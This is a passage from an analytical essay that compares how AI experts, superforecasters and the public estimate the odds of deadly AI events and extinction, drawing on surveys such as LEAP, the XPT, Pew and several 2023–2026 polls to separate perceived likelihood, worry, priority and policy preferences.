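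In the arguments that XPT teams wrote down, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that an AI system might have to succeed only once, or might use up resources that humans need to survive without setting out to kill them. The sceptics' arguments are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they don't bear on whether a faulty control system will one day kill 50 people. The public's median of 35% for the smaller event doesn't show whether people think that AI will probably stay harmless or that a disaster, if one comes, will be total.

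LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's summary of the survey contrasts them with the public only on the smaller event, so these estimates don't help to test premise 3, but they do show how seriously the experts take AI compared with other dangers. Assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share was about 30%. Some expected smaller disasters, such as the one given a 62% chance, to come first and frighten governments into preventing a larger one.

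### Which experts answered

The XPT's AI experts gave 12% for the same catastrophe, defined the same way, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. That is higher than the LEAP experts' figure even for rapid progress. The difference probably comes from the choice of experts, since AI advanced enormously between the two surveys and rising alarm would have made the later figure higher.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Of the 277 who answered the earlier survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The inversion claim is about people who build AI or do research on it, but most of this panel are economists or policy researchers who do neither.

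The mix of professions among LEAP's experts may not matter much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four professions' beliefs in the first three surveys. But those surveys covered AI's progress and its effects on areas such as work, science and medicine, and people who agree about how many work hours AI will assist may still disagree about whether it will kill anyone. If computer scientists are more worried about catastrophe than economists are, LEAP's 62% understates the gap between AI researchers and the public. If people in industry are calmer because they manage the risk, as Sjöberg's argument would suggest, removing the economists and policy staff might narrow the gap.

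### Studies in which the public sees more risk

In a 2024 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters saw more danger from AI than AI experts did. According to Hatz and colleagues' summary of the study, both groups favoured regulating AI, but the public considered society-wide risks more likely and more damaging. The voters also wanted slower AI development. These results directly contradict premise 3 because they cover perceived likelihood as well as worry.

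The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues appeared two years before LEAP's question about a deadly event, and public concern in YouGov's polls fell and recovered in between, so timing may account for part of the conflict. The two studies also asked about different things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues covered a range of risks, including both near-term and long-term harms from AI. A person who dislikes AI can rate every risk on such a list highly without having thought about any in particular. LEAP described one event, with a threshold and a deadline, to people used to making forecasts.

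Such ratings may reflect a general dislike of AI, which is widespread among the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry with 212 members of the public. Of the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. When asked about the next ten years or so, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected its effect to be negative. In addition, 56% of the public and 21% of practitioners said there was no area in which AI did more good than harm.

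Loakman and Lin asked about copyright, art, consciousness and AI's overall effect on society, but not about catastrophe or extinction. They recruited a convenience sample through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people trade survey answers, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The technology workers' answers didn't differ significantly from those of the rest of the public group, which fits YouGov's finding that experience in the industry makes little difference to fear of extinction.

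About half of the AI practitioners in the study thought the technology they work on will have a bad effect on society. Practitioners as a group were still much less negative than everyone else.

The two groups may agree more about which harms to expect. Both ranked damage to the reliability of information first among AI's negative effects. Loakman and Lin also cite a 2023 survey of 122 Germans by Brauner and colleagues, in which cybersecurity was the most critical concern when risk and likelihood were considered together. LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a deadly AI event.

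Premise 3 therefore holds for only some questions. When asked for the chance of a defined event, experts give higher odds than the public, clearly so for an event with 50 deaths but barely, if at all, for extinction. When asked to rate a broad set of society-wide risks, the public rates them higher than experts do. The LEAP result supports the inversion claim only if the gap at 50 deaths persists up to extinction, and nobody has published a comparison showing that it does.

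### Doubting the danger or doubting the technology

A low estimate of catastrophe can mean that someone trusts powerful AI, or that they don't expect it to exist. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the estimate is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI)

Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that powerful AI is coming and thinks it would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. Her neighbour thinks powerful AI is mostly hype and gives it a 40% chance of arriving, but a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. His overall estimate is 0.4 × 10%, or 4%. A survey that asked only for the overall estimate would show the two as nearly identical, with the researcher slightly more alarmed. Yet her neighbour thinks powerful AI would be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe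 if it were built. If both became certain that it was coming, he would be the more alarmed, at 10% to her 5%.

The public expects less of AI than experts do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's three groups about AI's capabilities and its effects. One question used a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their importance to society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Another question was about a benchmark from the evaluation group METR that measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert.

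| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level expected for AI in 2040 on Silver's scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
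| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public expected AI to be less important in 2040 and to reach the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts did. The groups disagreed less about the near future. All three gave median forecasts of between three and four hours for the length of task AI would manage by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

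*Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect much more AI progress than the public does, but significantly less than the leaders of the top AI companies do. The views on extinction risk that journalists quote from these leaders may differ from everyone else's partly because of how powerful the leaders think their products will become.

At the same time, the public was more pessimistic about AI's effects. Only 42% expected them to be positive overall, and 39% thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 58% of the experts thought it would make them better. The public is therefore like the neighbour in the example, who doubts that AI will have such large effects but dislikes the ones he expects. The experts expected larger effects, both good and bad. They gave higher odds of a deadly event than the public did and were more likely to expect AI to do good.

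Different views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive could account for all of LEAP's gap on deadly events. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which should be close to their chance that it will exist by then. If only AGI could cause a deadly event, which is unrealistic, the experts' 62% would imply a 78% chance of one given AGI. The public's 35% would imply the same 78% if they gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving, and more than 78% if they gave it less.

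The supposition is unrealistic because much weaker AI could cause an accident that kills 50 people, so the two factors matter less for LEAP's question than for extinction. A better test would be to have both groups assume the same AI progress and then estimate the risk. LEAP's scenarios do this for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, and the public's answers would show how dangerous people think AI would be if it became as capable as the experts expect.

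The XPT's organisers ran a test of this kind on AI experts and superforecasters. In the survey after the tournament, they asked both groups for the chance of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If the groups had disagreed only about whether the technology was coming, their answers should have converged.

| Median chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
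|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after the technology arrived. Extending the forecast by a century narrowed the gap much further, because the superforecasters' estimate tripled while the experts' barely rose. Evidently many superforecasters thought human-level AI would take a long time to become deadly, which fits Karger's later finding that sceptics and worried experts disagree largely about timing.

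These figures are rough. Only 23 AI experts answered the later questions, and those questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. During the tournament, the superforecasters had given 1% for extinction from any cause, without assuming anything about AI, so their 1% here may not reflect AI at all.

The public's estimates may be less settled than those of experts or superforecasters. If ordinary people give low odds of catastrophe because they doubt that AI will become very powerful, seeing it become powerful should raise those odds, even without new arguments about its dangers. But between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the level that LEAP's public expected AI to reach on Silver's scale by 2040 rose by only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

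## Likelihood, worry and priority as different measures of alarm

LEAP's experts gave higher odds of a deadly AI event than the public did, yet more of them expected AI to be good for the United States. This is a problem for premise 5, that higher odds amount to greater alarm. If the premise were true, the group that gave higher odds would also worry more and want stronger action. But experts worry less about AI in general than the public does, and the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked the same question about regulation.

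### How worried each group is

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States how they felt about AI. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups' answers in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

To find experts, Pew's staff listed people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, left out those based outside the US, and emailed the 7,933 whose addresses they had. According to Pew's account of its methods, the first invitations drew so few replies that the staff paused the survey, rewrote the email and eventually offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of the experts took part, close to ESPAI's 15%.

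The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading venue for machine-learning research, as well as trade shows, a finance summit and several meetings on AI's ethics and social effects. Margaret Mitchell's complaint that ESPAI left out the ethics conferences therefore doesn't apply to Pew. But some of Pew's experts may sell or manage AI rather than study it.

| Pew's 2024 surveys | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
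| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
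| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

On overall worry, then, the usual gap holds, as it did in the UCL survey, and it is very wide.

Pew's experts were less concerned than the public among both men and women. Among men, 46% of the public and 11% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Among women, the shares were 55% and 24%. Rowe and Wright's complaint about mismatched groups could apply to Pew's overall figures, because the percentages imply that fewer than a third of the experts were women, and women are warier of AI than men in both groups. But the gap exceeds 30 points for each sex, so the shortage of women among the experts can't explain it.

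Pew hardly asked about catastrophe, which is a bigger problem for the inversion debate. Its main question was about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", which is more likely to bring to mind a chatbot at work than a machine that overpowers humanity. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) lists seven specific worries, none about extinction or loss of control. In the closest item, Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Pew set no threshold for major harm, so one person could answer with mass unemployment in mind and another with the death of everyone.

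Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* updates the public's figures. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Pew didn't survey experts again for this update, so the 15% figure for experts is still from 2024.

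Adults under 30 are the exception to this stability, and they show that overall worry about AI can be a poor guide to fear of extinction. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, YouGov found that the share of under-30s concerned about AI ending humanity fell from 60% to 43%. YouGov's age groups are small, but both shifts exceeded ten points. Young adults seem to have become warier of AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Job losses are the obvious candidate, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

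### Why higher odds can go with less worry

Suppose an AI researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and a truck driver puts it at 2%. The researcher could still be less worried if she expects AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, while the driver expects nothing good from it. The evidence for this explanation is strong. Pew's experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, and three times as likely to expect it to benefit them personally.

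On ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence, about a third of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Pew would probably have recorded many of these researchers as more excited than concerned.

That is partly because Pew asked whether concern or excitement was stronger, not how strong either one was. If the researcher would rate her concern at 8 out of 10 and her excitement at 9, she counts as more excited than concerned. If the truck driver would rate his concern at 3 and his excitement at 1, he counts as more concerned than excited, although he is much less worried than she is. The 51% and 15% are therefore a more direct measure of whether people welcome AI than of how alarmed they are.

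Experts and the public may also be thinking of different harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story about a September 2026 poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Pew's list of worries partly supports this explanation. The public was much more worried than the experts about jobs and human connection, but the two groups were about equally worried about bias and inaccurate information. If the public simply disliked AI more, it should have been more worried about everything on the list.

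The gap over jobs partly reflects different expectations, since 64% of the public and 39% of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. But the public also worried more relative to its expectations. The share of the public highly concerned about job loss, 56%, was equal to seven-eighths of the share who expected it, while the experts' 25% was less than two-thirds of theirs. Experts can expect job losses without being very worried about them. They were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, by 62% to 33%, although they were less concerned about job loss overall.

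Human connection is a cleaner example, although it requires comparing two surveys. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts and the public were about equally likely to expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships (68% and 67%). But in Pew's survey, the public was far more worried than experts about AI reducing connection between people. The panels, years and wording differ, but it seems that two groups can consider a harm about equally likely and still feel quite differently about it, which contradicts Premise 5.

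A third possible explanation, that experts trust AI developers more than the public does, fits the data poorly. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That four-point difference can't account for the 36-point gap in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, so at least 40% of the experts distrusted the companies without being in that group.

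Trust may matter more for experts who work in industry. The Pew Research Center found that 39% of experts at private companies lacked confidence in AI companies, compared with 60% of those at universities, who were as distrustful as the public. The difference between the two groups of experts fits Sjöberg's argument that people see less risk in what they manage, but it could equally be that people who distrust AI companies avoid working for them.

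All of this concerns worry about AI in general. Testing premise 5 properly would require asking both researchers and the public how worried they are about extinction itself, and nobody appears to have done so in one survey. ESPAI came closest on the researchers' side when it asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. Researchers rated false information as deserving more concern than a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. But that question asks for a judgement, and a researcher can answer "extreme" without feeling worried.

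### Extinction as a likely event and a low priority

People can also think a disaster is likely without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain and two colleagues discuss a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that their magazine, The Argument, ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

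By these figures, voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI as a top issue, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who named AI come from the remaining 73% of voters, and make up between 5% and 6% of that group. These percentages are imprecise because the figures are rounded.

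A sceptic could conclude that the 27% don't really believe it. On this view, people agree with a pollster's alarming statement because it sounds plausible or because they dislike AI, then forget about it when the call ends. There is some evidence for this. Seven months before The Argument's poll, 53% of adults in the Yahoo/YouGov poll said AI was likely to destroy humanity, about twice The Argument's share. The samples and wording differed, but if people's beliefs were settled, those differences shouldn't halve the share who agree.

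Opinions about AI also shift when a question becomes more concrete. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Americans were fairly sceptical when asked abstract questions about AI in war. But when the pollsters described how the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group of respondents supported it. Changing the answer format can also greatly lower estimates of extinction risk, as it did among the college graduates in the XPT's companion survey.

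But low priority on its own is poor evidence of insincerity. Most people accept that they are likely to die of heart disease or cancer, but few would name either as one of the two most important issues facing the country. A voter may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that no government can prevent it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, so even a frightened voter may see little point in choosing a party on the issue. Respondents could also name only two issues, a severe limit, so "don't care" in The Argument's headline goes too far.

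Question format matters as much for priority as it does for probabilities. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, published the day before The Argument's poll began. In it, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. It is easy to call an issue urgent when the question covers nothing else, and AI does much worse when voters rank it against other issues. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* reports a ranking in which AI came 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other.

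Such rankings may also miss some concern about AI that people express as concern about another issue. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for displaced industries. Someone with that worry might name the economy as a top issue and never mention AI. This explanation can't apply to many of the 27%, however, because human extinction doesn't fall under any such everyday issue.

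Jain and colleagues think the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Jain compares it with abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The Argument's results slightly support this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The comparison is less comforting for extinction, because by the time people feel the effects it may be too late to prevent it.

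Researchers' priorities don't obviously differ from voters'. Few researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry in the UCL survey, and most work on something other than safety. If giving the risk a low priority proved that voters were insincere, it would prove the same about researchers.

### What each group wants done

Policy preferences might seem easier to compare than worry or priority, because people have to say what they want. A September 2026 CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs, and were more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

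This is a surprisingly mild demand from a public that mostly worries about AI acting on its own to harm people. Someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone, however slowly companies built it, ought to want it stopped, while wanting it slowed makes more sense for someone who thinks the danger depends on how companies build it. Many Americans do seem to think this, since half of those surveyed by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. The CBS result therefore gives the sceptic some support, but only against the idea that most people think extinction is nearly certain.

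Other polls agree that the public wants AI to slow down, though the size of the majority depends on the choices offered:

| Poll | Answers on the pace of AI |
|---|---|
| AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 77% slowly, to get it right first time; 23% quickly, to speed breakthroughs |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% carefully, to manage risks; about 20% rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China |
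| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The figures come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and Ortutay and Sanders. The two polls with the largest majorities offered no middle option and described the cautious choice in terms that few people would reject, such as having companies "get it right the first time."

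The share who think AI is moving too fast seems to have risen from 49% to 64% in three years, but much of that increase may come from the 19% who were uncertain in 2023. Among people with an opinion, the share was already 60% in 2023, compared with about 65% in the later poll.

Researchers were less united about the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI's respondents disagreed in 2023 about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. In the AIMS survey from the same year, hardly any members of the public thought progress was too slow. The public was judging the current pace, though, while the researchers were considering which pace would be best for humanity. A person could find progress uncomfortably fast and still think that faster progress would save more lives. But if the higher odds researchers gave for extinction made them more alarmed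 in practice, they should have been keener than the public to slow down, and there is no sign that they were.

The researchers sound more decided about safety. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. The closest figure for the public comes from the AP-NORC poll, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That majority is larger, but the question is easier to agree with, because people only had to say that human control matters, and the phrase can mean anything from preventing a machine takeover to keeping a person behind the wheel of a truck. The researchers had to compare the priority that safety research should have with the priority it already had, so someone who thought it vital but well funded might have asked for no change.

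More safety research means more grants and jobs in AI researchers' own field, while a slowdown could put some of them out of work. Members of the public would give up much less in a slowdown, especially if, like most people in Pew's survey, they don't expect to benefit from AI. So some of the difference in what the two groups want may reflect what they stand to gain or lose from each policy rather than how frightened they are.

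Pew put one policy question to both groups in the same words, asking whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 60% of the public and 56% of the experts said not far enough, and among people with an opinion the share was roughly 70% in both groups. The groups were much closer on this question than on whether AI concerns them more than it excites them, where they were 36 points apart. Majorities of both groups, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well.

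The match may not have lasted, because the public has since become more critical of the government. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Pew's question also concerned "the use" of AI, which covers loan decisions and deepfakes as well as the training of dangerous systems, so researchers and members of the public who wanted more regulation may have wanted different laws.

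A better survey would ask the same people about all three kinds of alarm. Rethink Priorities came close in April 2023, when it asked 2,444 American adults about the odds of extinction, about their worry over AI's negative effects, and about a pause in some AI research. It didn't ask a matching sample of AI researchers the same questions.
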